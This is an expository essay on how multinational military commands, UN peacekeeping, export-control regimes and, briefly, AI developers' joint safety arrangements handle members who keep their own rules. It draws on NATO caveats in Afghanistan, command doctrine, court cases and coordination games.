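# Joint Oversight Bodies Whose Members Keep Their Own Operating Rules and Safety Policies

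## What a joint body with independent members is

A joint body is an organisation or command that coordinates or oversees several members without owning or fully commanding them. The members can be states, agencies or companies, and each keeps its own rules while taking part in the common work. NATO's force in Afghanistan worked this way, UN peacekeeping forces still do, and a looser version has begun to appear among the companies that build advanced AI systems. The arrangement causes little trouble when the common task and the members' rules are compatible, and most of what people have learned about it comes from occasions when they conflicted.

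*NATO at War*, the opening chapter of a Princeton University Press book about the alliance in Afghanistan, begins with a riot in Meymaneh, a city in the country's north-west. Norway ran the city's provincial reconstruction team, a small unit of soldiers and civilians that supported the Afghan authorities, as part of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). In the chapter's account, a crowd attacked the Norwegians in the spring of 2006 and they called for help. ISAF's command could not send the nearest troops because of national caveats, which are limits that members place on what their people may do for the joint body. The German caveat kept German soldiers inside their own area. The British eventually sent a relief force, and a senior American general later called the episode "a near thing".

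The joint task here was to keep NATO's outposts safe. Germany had its own reasons for its restriction, which ordinarily caused no problems. The restriction conflicted with the task only when a call for help came from the wrong side of a boundary. Much of the design of joint bodies concerns who knows about such conflicts beforehand and who decides what to do when they occur.

The story is shaky as history, though. The chapter cites only one interview, with an unnamed American officer in Brussels in July 2007, and the official record differs on basic facts. The Norwegian Commission on Afghanistan's *A Good Ally* (2016), the report of an independent inquiry, dates the attack to 7 February 2006 and counts six wounded Norwegian soldiers. It connects the riot with a Danish newspaper's cartoons of the prophet Muhammad, while the chapter attributes it to a misunderstanding about an aid organisation.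 Neither the report's account of the attack nor Forsvaret's *Stridslogg fra angrepet på Banken*, the camp's English-language log from that day, which the Norwegian armed forces later published, mentions caveats. According to the log, a quick reaction force scrambled at 10:52 but "has no transport" at 11:02, the minute in which the crowd breached the main gate. The force was on its way twenty minutes later, was not on its way at 11:38, and came in through the back gate at 15:06.

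That force was British, and its job was to respond to such emergencies. Four months earlier, *UK Plays Key Role in Northern Afghanistan Security* (2005), a British government release carried by Wired-Gov, had announced that Britain was providing a reaction force for all the NATO teams across the north, based outside Mazar-e Sharif. The Independent's *British troops sent to riot-hit Afghan town* identified the relief force as this unit. According to ZMSBw's *ISAF*, a map commentary by the German armed forces' own historians, Germany's area of responsibility from 2003 consisted of four north-eastern provinces, which did not include Meymaneh's province, Faryab. Air support came sooner than the relief force. The log records aircraft arriving at 11:33, and RFE/RL's *Afghanistan* (2006) reported that two Dutch F-16s flew over the crowd. So, as far as the log shows, the delay came from a shortage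 of transport. This doesn't fully rule out caveats as a cause, because the log records only what the camp heard, and the camp may never have known whether headquarters considered German troops and passed them over. But the documents from that week give no reason to think that a caveat delayed the relief.

Better evidence comes from the same Norwegian team a year or two later. In 2007 and 2008 it fought insurgents in Ghormach, a district just across the provincial border, where a different ISAF regional command was in charge. The team depended on German reaction forces and medical helicopters. The Norwegian Commission on Afghanistan found that these could leave the northern region only in an emergency, and that the German authorities did not want to operate in Ghormach at all because fighting there might exceed the limits set by the German parliament. The Norwegian authorities looked for a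 way around these restrictions. One proposal was to move the provincial border so that Ghormach would lie inside the northern region and the German rule could stay the same. ISAF eventually treated the district as part of Faryab, but the commission says the benefits were short-lived.

### Between a hierarchy and a forum

Unlike a commander in a single hierarchy, the head of a joint body cannot dismiss or punish a member for refusing an order. In June 1999 the American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered British troops to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo so that Russia could not reinforce a unit it had sent there. According to *NATO at War*, the British general Mike Jackson, who was serving under Clark, refused and told Clark he would not start a third world war for him. Clark appealed without success to the head of the British armed forces. In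 NATO slang, Jackson had played the red card, the right of a member's designated officer to refuse a task on the member's behalf.

The red card rests on a split in authority. A state that lends troops keeps full command, meaning complete authority over the force, and gives the joint body only operational control, a limited authority to direct the troops to agreed tasks. The soldiers then answer both to the joint body and to their own government, an arrangement known as a dual chain of command. Both chains appear in the Meymaneh log. At 11:01 the chief of staff of NATO's northern headquarters approved the aircraft, and at 11:40 an "NCC" promised to support any decision the camp made. The initials probably stand for Norway's National Contingent Command, where Vaagland, a Norwegian officer who wrote about the Meymaneh team, had served.

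A discussion forum has the opposite limitation, in that it assigns no tasks. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, where legislators from member countries meet, recognised in a text on caveats that states may set the terms on which they join a mission, and added that they should tell the other participants before deployment. The Assembly had no troops to move and could not make a government comply. ISAF, by contrast, was able to send a reserve to Meymaneh, as NATO's spokesman told reporters the next day (Appathurai, 2006, *Background briefing*).

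How much a joint body can ask of its members depends first on its mandate, which defines its purpose, its powers and who may change the mandate. ISAF's mandate came from the UN Security Council, and an RFE/RL analysis in February 2006 listed its vagueness among the force's weak points, along with caveats. The rules of engagement rank below the mandate and are orders on when and how troops may use force. They normally apply to the whole force, and a caveat narrows them for one member's troops. NATO had just loosened ISAF's rules of engagement when the crowd gathered in Meymaneh. Analysts told RFE/RL that the new rules could have let the Norwegians open fire earlier than they reportedly did, so the joint rules acted as an upper limit and the troops there stayed well below it.

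Some caveats are declared and others are not. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, cite NATO generals who put the number of known restrictions in Afghanistan at between 50 and 80. Nobody had a count of the undeclared ones. Some of those were instructions that governments preferred not to publish. Others came from the units themselves, which avoided certain operations because they expected political controversy at home. A commander can plan around a declared limit but may discover an undeclared one only when he gives the order. More than one senior officer described undeclared caveats to the two researchers as "insidious".

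A member can also limit its participation without writing any rule, by sending less equipment than it has. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, the US government let Apache helicopters deploy to Albania and then, according to *NATO at War*, set training requirements and delayed supporting units so that the helicopters never went into action. Outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate shortage from an ordinary one, which is another reason for caution in interpreting the missing transport at Meymaneh.

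Two procedural rules, the dual key and the no-undercut rule, recur in many kinds of joint body. A dual key requires separate consent from two authorities before an action. The Norwegians faced something close to this in Ghormach, where they needed formal authorisation from both regional commands before crossing the border for any operation that ISAF's commander had not himself initiated. Under a no-undercut rule, which is weaker, a member promises to consult before approving something that another member has refused, but may still approve it afterwards.

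### Why members keep their own rules

It would be simpler if members dropped their separate rules on joining. They rarely do, and the reasons are mostly good ones.

The plainest reason members keep their own rules is domestic law. German officers in northern Afghanistan could not set aside a limit imposed by their parliament, even when the Norwegians badly needed the helicopters. NATO's planners knew this, and Saideman and Auerswald quote a description of the alliance's early plan for Afghanistan as broad enough for nations to opt out of missions in which they "could not legally allow their troops to participate". Without that option, some governments would presumably have sent no troops.

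Governments also answer to voters for what happens to their soldiers and what their soldiers do, while a multinational headquarters does not. One Dutch government fell in 2002 after a report on the failure of Dutch troops at Srebrenica in Bosnia, and another fell in 2010 over whether to stay in Afghanistan. A minister who could lose office over a deployment will want a say in how the joint body uses the troops. Saideman and Auerswald trace much of the variation in caveats to countries' political institutions. A company's directors answer to its owners and regulators in a roughly similar way.

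Members can also honestly disagree about risk. Clark and Jackson were looking at the same airport and the same Russian unit, but Clark thought NATO might lose control of the mission if the Russians got in first, while Jackson thought blocking the runways might start a much larger war. No rulebook would have settled that disagreement, and a British government that had given up its veto would have had to accept the American estimate of the risk.

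Distrust is another reason members stay independent. In Bosnia, American officials believed that French officers were warning Serbs of planned raids on war-crimes suspects, including Radovan Karadžić, and publicly accused France. According to *NATO at War*, the French government denied that this was its policy but did not deny that officers had given such warnings. A member that suspects its partners of leaking, or of wanting to draw it into a fight it didn't choose, has reason to withhold information and keep its right to refuse.

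### What it costs

Members have these reasons for keeping separate rules, but the rules also have drawbacks. The most direct is a gap, a task within the joint body's mandate that no available member will do. After the trouble of 2006, the allies tried to close the worst of these gaps. DefenceTalk's *NATO leaders agree to more troop flexibility in Afghanistan* quotes an official as saying that all 26 allies agreed at their Riga summit that November to support one another in emergencies, with the force commander judging what counted as one. The promise covers a case like Meymaneh but does little for one like Ghormach, where the Norwegians wanted German support for operations they had planned in advance and the German limits still applied.

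Separate rules also delay joint operations, because an officer who is unsure whether a task falls within his instructions has to call home and wait for an answer. In Ghormach, according to the Norwegian Commission on Afghanistan, the double authorisation also made the force's movements easier for insurgents to predict.

Burdens also fall unevenly. By the end of 2009 Canada had lost 138 soldiers killed in action in Afghanistan and had a contingent of about 2,830 there; Germany had lost 29, with a contingent of about 4,245. *NATO at War*, which compiled these figures, warns that NATO's troop counts are inexact. The gap is too wide for inexact counts to explain, but it isn't a measure of caveats either. Canada sent troops to the south, where security was worst, and a country can avoid dangerous ground by never volunteering for it. The figures do explain the resentment among allies. Some contingents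 were called "ration-consumers", and American officials complained about Germany in particular, whose troops in the north could not move to respond to contingencies, according to SpaceWar's *NATO Afghan Caveats Harmful*. In a leaked cable, US Embassy Oslo's *Norway, ISAF and the Faryab PRT* (2006), Norwegian defence officials confirm in May 2006 that Norway would lift a caveat of its own. The cable is available only in an unofficial copy, so it deserves some caution.

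Unclear responsibility is harder to see and possibly worse. The district of Ghormach was formally assigned to a Spanish-led team on the far side of a mountain chain, but neither that team nor either of the two regional commands had taken the initiative there. Nobody had broken a rule, and the district kept deteriorating until the Norwegians went in, even though it was not their responsibility.

### AI developers, and how far the comparison goes

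The large AI developers have started to build joint arrangements of their own. Each developer follows its own frontier safety policy, a set of published rules that require stronger safeguards when an AI reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. Some policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Developers have also begun to discuss embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press reported under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

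The resemblance to a military coalition is limited. Allies in a war want the same side to win, and an ally that holds back weakens an effort it also depends on. Developers compete for customers, and one that pauses may lose them to one that doesn't. A developer that adopts a competitor clause openly acknowledges this. Most of the developers' joint bodies also issue no orders. The companies have lent them nothing comparable to a battalion, so there is no operational control to limit and usually no instruction to refuse with a red card. On the scale from forum to hierarchy, most of these bodies are close to the forum end.

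A safety policy also differs somewhat from a caveat, because a caveat restricts what a member does on the joint body's behalf, while a safety policy governs what a company does on its own account, whether or not a joint body exists. The main similarities are that both kinds of limit can be declared or undeclared, and that several sets of rules, each reasonable by itself, can leave something uncovered.

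The evidence comes from founding texts, formal models, laboratory games, comparisons between countries, official inquiries into failed operations, and studies of industries and supervisors that oversee one another. For AI developers, it comes from their written policies, their joint tests and agreements, and a short record of incidents. A founding text can establish what the members agreed to, but finding out what they did takes an inquiry or a log.

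## How mandates and dual chains of command are written

A founding text records what the members hand over to a joint body, what they keep, and sometimes what happens when the two conflict. At Beauvais on 3 April 1918, the British, French and American governments used only five sentences to give the French general Ferdinand Foch authority over their armies on the Western Front. WWI Today reproduces the text. It made Foch responsible for coordinating the Allied armies and for the strategic direction of operations. The national commanders kept control of tactics, and each could appeal to his own government if he thought an order from Foch endangered his army.

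That right of appeal worked much like a red card. A commander could appeal to his own government on the strength of his own opinion, and no allied council judged between him and Foch. But the right covered only danger to his army, so he could not appeal an order he thought merely pointless. The agreement also leaves open whether he had to carry out the order while his government decided, which in a retreat could determine the outcome before the government replied.

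Within a month the Allies were arguing over the meaning of the Beauvais agreement. In *File No. 763.72Su/86*, the American liaison officer Frazier described a meeting of the Supreme War Council, the Allies' political body, on 1 and 2 May. The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, favoured a supreme command in principle but thought the Beauvais text could be read in two ways. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, called the right of appeal a very important reservation. Orlando accepted Beauvais for the Italian troops in France, but for the Italian front he agreed only to the arrangement made at Doullens in March, under which Foch coordinated armies without directing them.

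The agreement's five sentences are a poor guide to how the command worked in practice. According to *Unity of Command in Afghanistan* (Hope, 2008), a Canadian officer's paper for the US Army War College, the American commander John Pershing had a presidential mandate to resist feeding his troops piecemeal into other armies, but he let American divisions serve under French command in mid-1918 because of the crisis at the front. Foch compared himself to the leader of an orchestra, telling Pershing's liaison officer that anyone who would not play when he raised his baton should stay away from the concert.

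### NATO's ladder of authority

NATO has replaced phrases like "strategic direction" with a ranked set of defined terms. The definitions below come from *AJP-01*, NATO's most general doctrine, which Britain publishes with its own additions.

| Level | What the commander may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on every aspect of operations and administration | Exists only within a national service; no NATO commander has it |
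| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces, delegate the lower levels | No responsibility for administration |
| Operational control | Direct forces to specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place | No separate use of parts of a unit; no control of administration or logistics |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks within a mission | A higher authority sets the mission |
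| Tactical control | Direct movements and manoeuvres in detail, usually locally | Only what the assigned task requires |

If a government lends NATO an infantry battalion of 600 under operational command, the NATO commander can move it from one region to another and attach one of its companies to a different force. If the government grants only operational control, for escorting convoys on a southern road until the autumn, the commander can direct the battalion along that road but cannot detach a company for another task. A subordinate with tactical command could tell the battalion to hold a particular bridge overnight as part of the escort mission. An officer at the bridge with tactical control could direct the vehicles across it.

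The step from operational command to operational control is the one that governments argue over. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) distinguishes the two partly by geography and partly by unit structure. Under operational command, a commander, in most cases NATO's supreme commander in Europe, can use the forces anywhere in his area of operations. Under operational control, he can use them only within a plan approved by the North Atlantic Council, the member governments' body, and must keep units intact unless the government agrees otherwise. The doctrine gives practical reasons for this, such as supply. If a contingent has only one repair workshop, a company separated from it can't operate for long.

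A commander cannot delegate more authority than he received, so a condition that a government sets at the top applies at every level of command below. NATO lists administrative regulations and discipline as national matters, and adds that states may also restrict the use of their maintenance, supply, transport and some medical care. The German limit on medical helicopters in Ghormach was one such restriction.

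Although the ladder makes a transfer of authority precise, each nation sets its own conditions, so two battalions that are both under "operational control" can be available for very different tasks. The label defines the most a commander could ask of a unit, and he needs the list of caveats to find out what he can actually ask.

### Operational authority in the United Nations

The UN divides authority similarly but uses its own terms. *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (United Nations, 2019), the current policy, defines "operational authority" as the authority that states transfer to the UN to use their troops and police for mandated tasks. This gives the UN full authority to issue operational directives, but only within the Security Council's mandate, for an agreed period, and in the mission area. The authority passes from the Secretary-General to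 a head of mission, usually a civilian in the larger missions, and the force commander then exercises "operational command and control" over the troops.

Pay, allowances and promotion stay with the contributing states, as the United Nations (2008) set out in the policy's previous version. Discipline does too, but its division has become more complicated. Under the current policy, the contributing state has the right to investigate its own soldiers and is responsible for punishing them. The UN may make preliminary inquiries, investigate by itself if the state fails to start in time, and send an offender home, which is about the most severe action it can take against a soldier.

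On paper, a UN force commander can assign separate tasks to parts of a contingent, which a NATO commander with operational control cannot do. Under the UN's 2008 policy, he had to consult the contingent's commander and get approval from UN headquarters. The current definition provides for consultation with the national commander "as appropriate" and no longer mentions approval from headquarters.

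The two organisations differ most over instructions from home. NATO accepts in its doctrine that national chains of command often exist alongside its own. The United Nations forbids its uniformed personnel to act on national instructions and requires them to report any they receive to their UN superiors immediately. The drafters evidently expected governments to send such instructions, because the same paragraph requires the mission to report contrary ones to UN headquarters in New York, which then takes the matter up with the government. It sets no penalty. Policy documents cannot show how often governments send such instructions or how many soldiers report them. The policy was due for review in October 2021, but a UN training text, *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2026), still cites it as the governing one.

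A contributing state may have its own written policy that conflicts with the UN's. The best-known is Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), which President Clinton signed in May 1994, seven months after 18 American soldiers under American command died in Mogadishu. According to the summary his administration published, the president may place American troops under a UN commander's operational control case by case but will never relinquish command. A foreign commander may not change the mission the president agreed to, separate units, divide their supplies, discipline or promote anyone, or alter the troops' internal organisation. American officers still report separately to their own superiors, and are to refer an order to them if it is illegal or outside the agreed mandate and they cannot resolve the matter with the UN commander.

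PDD-25 contradicts the UN policy on at least two points. The UN policy allows the UN commander to task sub-units, but PDD-25 forbids him to separate them. UN personnel may not act on national instructions, yet American officers have standing orders from home about which UN orders to question. An American officer in a UN force would have to break one text or the other, unless negotiators had settled the conflict before he deployed. The negotiated terms of each contribution, which the public rarely sees, may therefore matter more than either general text.

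### One order, step by step

Suppose a UN force commander learns that a militia is about to attack a market town. The nearest troops are a battalion from a country whose parliament approved patrols but was nervous about anything more. The commander wants one of the battalion's companies in the town by morning.

He first has to establish that he can give the order. The town must be inside the mission area, the task must fall within the mandate, and the rules of engagement must permit the force that the company will probably need. The head of mission must also agree to moving troops within the mission area. The order then goes down the UN chain to the battalion.

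The country's senior officer in the mission, its national contingent commander, now compares the order with his instructions from home. Formally, his role is administrative and he has no operational say. But United Nations policy gives him legitimate grounds to intervene over a "military employment issue", a disagreement that arises because the UN uses a unit differently from how national doctrine or guidance would, for instance in its tasks, location or rules of engagement. This definition seems broad enough to cover almost any objection a government might raise.

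A contingent commander must raise an issue with the force commander first and then with the head of mission. If neither satisfies him, he can submit it to his government, which may take it up with the head of the UN's peace operations department in New York. The force commander can send the department his own account through the head of mission. NATO doctrine more briefly describes a similar route, in which irreconcilable differences may go up the chain of command to the strategic level. On the national side, a British contingent commander would call the Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, near London, whose chief normally appoints him.

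The government can then accept the order, refuse it, or accept a changed version, in which the company might guard the road into the town without entering it. The UN provisions on these disputes don't set a deadline for the answer or specify whether the order stands in the meantime. A government that replies only after the attack has in effect refused the order without having to say so.

After a refusal, the force commander has to look for another unit, shrink the task to what the battalion may do, or leave the town uncovered. He can complain to UN headquarters in New York, but he cannot punish the contingent commander, whose career depends on people at home. The force commander does now know about the limit and can plan around it next time.

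An experienced commander would probably have avoided most of this by calling the contingent commander before writing the order, which the UN's phrase about consultation allows. A call is faster and spares everyone embarrassment, but it also means that the orders most likely to be refused are never issued. A researcher who later counted refused orders in such a mission might find none, and could not tell whether the contingents had obeyed every order or the mission commander had stopped issuing ones they might refuse.

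### Choices in drafting a mandate

A mandate's drafters must settle how broad the task is, who interprets it, how members make decisions, whether they must declare their caveats, how the text can change and how a member leaves. Each question has several workable answers, all with drawbacks.

ISAF's mandate was narrow at first and later became much broader. Security Council Resolution 1386 of December 2001 authorised the force to help maintain security in Kabul and its surroundings, a task that a few thousand troops could attempt but that left out most of the country. Resolution 1510 of October 2003 extended the task beyond Kabul "as resources permit". It removed the legal boundary but assigned no troops to the new territory, so members chose which provinces to take on, and a district like Ghormach could go unattended.

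The Beauvais agreement left each army's commander to judge whether an order endangered his army. This reassures members but makes the joint commander's authority uncertain, because he cannot know beforehand what each of them will regard as dangerous. Under United Nations policy, by contrast, a mission's senior legal adviser has the final authority on legal questions at mission level, subject to the legal office in New York. That gives everyone in the mission a single reading of the mandate, but a government that dislikes the reading can still keep its troops in barracks.

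Decision rules range from command by one person to unanimity. NATO's "coordinating authority" falls between the two. An officer who holds it can require the parties to consult but cannot compel them to agree, and refers the matter to a higher authority if discussion fails. Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, describes how the four leading powers in the Crimean War ran the campaign jointly and had to bargain over every action, which caused delay and left them without a clear plan. Morey adds that groups that need consensus tend to choose the option that offends nobody over the one that would work best.

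Morey also reports, from tests on all wars since 1816, that coalitions win more often when their members surrender more control. This is evidence for strong mandates, but the wins may have other causes. States choose their command structures, and by Morey's account they give up control mostly when they have no alternative, as in the spring of 1918. Frightened members may also try harder in every other way. The Allies of 1918 had a large American army arriving as well as a new commander, and Morey acknowledges that the army's contribution cannot be dismissed.

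A duty to declare caveats looks like the least demanding of these provisions, and NATO's own publications contain good models. In a reservation to an earlier edition of *AJP-3.3*, the air operations doctrine, France stated that it "will not implement paragraph 3.3.2.f". Germany entered several reservations to *AJP-3.2*, the land operations doctrine, including one declining to support a separate command for psychological operations. An officer from any member country can look these up and see exactly which governments reject which provisions. But governments settle doctrine in peacetime, with no troops at stake, so they risk little by being candid.

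For actual missions NATO's language is softer. Certification of forces from non-member countries is supposed to identify their caveats. For forces in general, the doctrine is that the receiving commander "needs to be aware" of any caveats, which leaves him to find out and doesn't require governments to tell him. A stricter duty would have drawbacks, because a declared limit can leak to the enemy, and a government that must list its caveats in advance may list more than it needs, just to be safe. The UN's rule is stricter still and requires soldiers to report instructions from home, but it relies on an officer informing on the government that employs him.

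Procedures for changing a mandate matter because the first text is usually wrong about something. Foch's mandate grew in three steps in less than three weeks. According to the reference entry *Abbeville Conference*, he received the task of coordination on 26 March 1918, strategic direction on 3 April and the title of commander-in-chief on 14 April. Each step needed the governments' assent, which came at different times. A transcription of unclear origin, hosted by USGenNet, dates President Wilson's approval of the appointment to 16 April, and Reading (1918), in *File No. 763.72/9617*, the British ambassador's note to Washington, reported France's agreement to the new title only on 18 April. The German army was advancing, and this was about as fast as amendment by consent can go. In calmer times, any member that benefits from the existing text can delay a change to it.

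Exit clauses tend to be short and vague. The United Nations policy requires a state that withdraws its contingent early to give "adequate prior notification" but does not specify a number of days. PDD-25 reserved the right to end American participation at any time. A longer notice period would protect the remaining members from a sudden loss of troops, but it would also deter governments from joining and be hard to enforce against a state that had already decided to leave. In practice, the threat of leaving gives a member some influence over every other provision, including those that appear to bind it.

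### Vetoes, discretion and the no-undercut rule

Export-control regimes involve the same choices in a civilian setting. Governments that want to keep dangerous technology from certain buyers agree on lists of goods, but each government issues its own licences to its own companies. One country's refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. Members' companies also compete, so a country that refuses a licence loses the sale to one that approves it.

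If country A refuses a manufacturer a licence to export a precision machine tool that can make weapons parts, and the buyer turns to a manufacturer in country B, then B's obligations depend on which regime applies.

Under the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist countries from 1950 to 1994, no member could approve the sale of a fully embargoed item alone. An exception required unanimity, so any other member could veto it. This closed the gap between the members' policies but caused constant friction, since the most cautious government, usually the American one, could block everyone else's exports. It also depended on members telling the truth. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for ship propellers, fitted with Norwegian-made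 controllers. The licence application described simpler equipment, so the committee never reviewed the real sale and no member could veto it.

COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has no veto. Under its founding document, each participating state alone decides whether to transfer or deny an item, so B may approve the sale of the machine tool. If the tool is on the arrangement's list of sensitive goods and A refused an essentially identical sale within the previous three years, B must notify the other members within 60 days of approving the sale. By the time A learns that B has undercut it, it is too late to object. The rule still has some value, because governments can see afterwards who approved what, and a country that keeps undercutting others will become known for it. Members as different as the United States and Russia were also able to agree on the rule.

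The no-undercut rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group (which covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons) fall between the two. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's version, B has to consult A before approving the sale. A can then explain its refusal, which may rest on intelligence that B lacks. B may still approve the sale after hearing A's reasons.

How much the rule covers depends on its wording. The Australia Group applies it only to an export that is "essentially identical" to the refused one, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same recipient. A buyer may therefore escape it by setting up a new front company. The group also excludes refusals under national catch-all powers, which governments use to stop unlisted goods on suspicion, although a warning from another country would often be most useful in those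 cases. The rule also depends on members reporting their refusals promptly. A government may hesitate because reporting a refused sale also alerts its competitors to a willing customer.

Of the three rules, no-undercut seems to offer the most coordination a member can accept without giving up its power to decide. This judgement rests on the rules' design, because the regimes keep their refusals and consultations confidential and outsiders cannot count how often a consultation changed anyone's mind.

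### Legal responsibility

When lent troops harm someone, a court has to decide whose act it was. The rulings do not support holding a state liable merely because it keeps full command, although it seems natural for liability to follow control. States keep full command over their contingents everywhere, so that rule would make them always liable.

The general rule is Article 7 of the articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted in 2011. When a state places one of its organs, such as a battalion, at an organisation's disposal, the battalion's conduct counts as the organisation's act if the organisation exercises "effective control" over that conduct. The test depends on the facts of the particular act. The commission recognises in its commentary that states keep disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction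 over their peacekeepers. The troops are therefore never wholly the organisation's, which is why a test is necessary. The commission also accepts that a single act might be attributable to both the organisation and the state.

The European Court of Human Rights had used a different test in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007). In March 2000, in a part of Kosovo where French troops led the NATO force, children found unexploded cluster bombs left from the 1999 air campaign. Gadaf Behrami died and his brother lost his sight. Their father argued that French troops had known about the bombs and failed to mark or clear them. In the joined case, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that the NATO force had detained him without trial. The court asked whether the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the mission, and concluded that the Council had. It attributed mine clearance to the UN's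 civil administration and the detention to the UN. It declared the complaints inadmissible because the UN was not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges knew that the contributing states had kept some authority over their troops, for reasons that included safety and discipline, but held that this did not matter so long as NATO's operational command was effective. The states therefore bore no liability under the convention, even though they retained full command in NATO's sense. The International Law Commission later objected in its commentary that operational control would be more relevant, since ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act itself. That objection seems right, because the Security Council had no say in whether a French patrol put tape around a field.

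Dutch courts reached the opposite result on different facts. Hasan Nuhanović was a UN interpreter at Srebrenica. In July 1995 the Dutch battalion made his brother leave its compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed his brother and father. The Netherlands argued that only the UN could be responsible because the battalion was under UN command. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument in September 2013. It applied the test of effective control and accepted that the UN and the state could both be responsible for the same act. It upheld a finding that the Dutch government had effective control because it was closely involved in the decisions about evacuation.

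The Dutch government's actions in those days decided the matter, rather than its retained full command, which was the same before and after the town fell. A later case brought by the relatives' association Mothers of Srebrenica shows this more clearly. In 2019 the Supreme Court held the state responsible only for conduct after the government had become involved. It limited the state's liability to 10 per cent of the damages for about 350 men whom the battalion had sent out of the compound, because they would have had only a small chance of surviving had they stayed.

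A member that uses its control over a particular decision is likely to be liable for that decision, while one that only keeps the power in reserve often isn't. However, the appeal court in the Nuhanović case also gave weight to whether the state had the power to prevent the conduct. If courts took that reasoning further, a red card, which lets a government refuse an order, could itself make the government liable for orders it allowed to proceed. So far, courts have mostly looked for actual involvement.

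The victims also need a court that can hear their claims. The UN has immunity from national courts, which the European Court of Human Rights upheld in the Srebrenica litigation in 2013. If a court attributes an act to the UN alone, victims may therefore receive no compensation. Voters expect ministers to watch closely what their soldiers do abroad, but a ministry concerned mainly with liability would stay out of individual decisions, particularly difficult ones.

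## Models and laboratory games of coordination

An officer in a dual chain of command will sometimes receive conflicting instructions. The founding texts set out what he should do, and political scientists use a model from economics to predict what he will do. In this model, a principal, such as a government or employer, delegates work to an agent who has his own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. In a joint body, the agent has two principals, the joint commander and the authorities at home.

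A simple version fits on one line. Take the battalion commander whom a UN force commander wants to defend a market town, and suppose his own government would rather he stayed out. He goes if

*v* + *q* × *J* > *p* × *H*

Here *v* is how much he himself wants to defend the town. *J* is the harm the joint body can do him if he refuses, and *q* is the chance that it does. *H* is the harm his government can do him if he goes, and *p* is the chance that it does. Suppose that, on his own scale, he rates the harm of a lost promotion at 40 and puts the chance of losing it at 80 per cent. He rates the harm of a bad report from the force commander at 5 and considers it certain if he refuses. Defending the town is worth 15 to him. The left side comes to 20 and the right side to 32, so he stays in barracks.

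Other plausible numbers mostly give the same answer, because *J* is nearly always small. The UN can do little more to punish a soldier than send him home, where his ministry may be grateful to him. NATO can threaten little more than that. *NATO at War* describes how the alliance decides by consensus and depends on voluntary contributions, so a commander who punishes a contingent risks losing it.

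The joint body therefore gains compliance mainly by changing the right-hand side. At Meymaneh, the message promising support for any decision the camp made brought *H* close to zero for the officers there. A force commander who wins over a government has the same effect, which is presumably why the UN's procedure for disputed orders leads to talks with the capital. The commander can also succeed when the home authorities have no view, or when the officer cares enough about the task to accept the damage to his career.

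Surprising the home government probably works only once. *How to Kill a Military Career*, a paper on "double-hatted" commanders in the Kosovo war, describes how the principals learned during the war to anticipate what their agent would do. Double-hatted commanders hold a national and an allied post at the same time. Wesley Clark, for example, commanded both NATO's and America's forces in Europe, but his American post didn't get Mike Jackson to obey him at Pristina or get him the use of the Apaches.

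The model's main weakness is that it can explain almost any refusal after the fact. Nobody observes *v* or *p*, so a critic can always choose values that fit. Testing the model requires comparing officers or countries that face different home penalties but are otherwise similar.

### When the least careful member decides the result

A government's wishes depend partly on what it expects the other members to do, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. In export control, for instance, a government that expects another member to approve a sale has little reason to make its own companies forgo it. Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's result depends on the lowest effort in the group.

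The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. The economist Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives its design and results in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. The experimenters then announced the lowest choice, and the group played again. In dollars, each student earned per round

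payoff = 0.2 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.1 × (own choice) + 0.6

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. A student who expected everyone else to choose 7 did best by choosing 7 too, so nobody had a reason to cheat.

The large groups failed anyway. Their choices varied widely at first and then fell, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students had reached 1. They seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, by changing the 0.1 in the formula to zero, 84 per cent chose 7 at once and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 per cent of the same students were at 1, despite having just cooperated almost perfectly.

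When students played in pairs under the original payoffs, 90 per cent of those who kept the same partner reached 7 within seven rounds. Those who changed partners each round showed no clear trend.

A short calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a player expects the others either to all choose 7 or to leave the minimum at 1, and let *p* now be the chance that they all choose 7. Choosing 7 earns 1.30*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) on average, while choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain, so 7 does at least as well only when *p* is at least one half. No number in between has a higher average payoff than the better of 1 and 7, because each extra step costs 0.10 and returns 0.20 with probability *p*.

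If each of the other players independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7, the chance that all of them do so falls quickly as the group grows.

| Group size | Chance that all the others choose 7 | Average payoff from choosing 7 | Payoff from choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | $1.18 | $0.70 |
| 4 | 73% | $0.97 | $0.70 |
| 7 | 53% | $0.74 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 48% | $0.67 | $0.70 |
| 15 | 23% | $0.37 | $0.70 |

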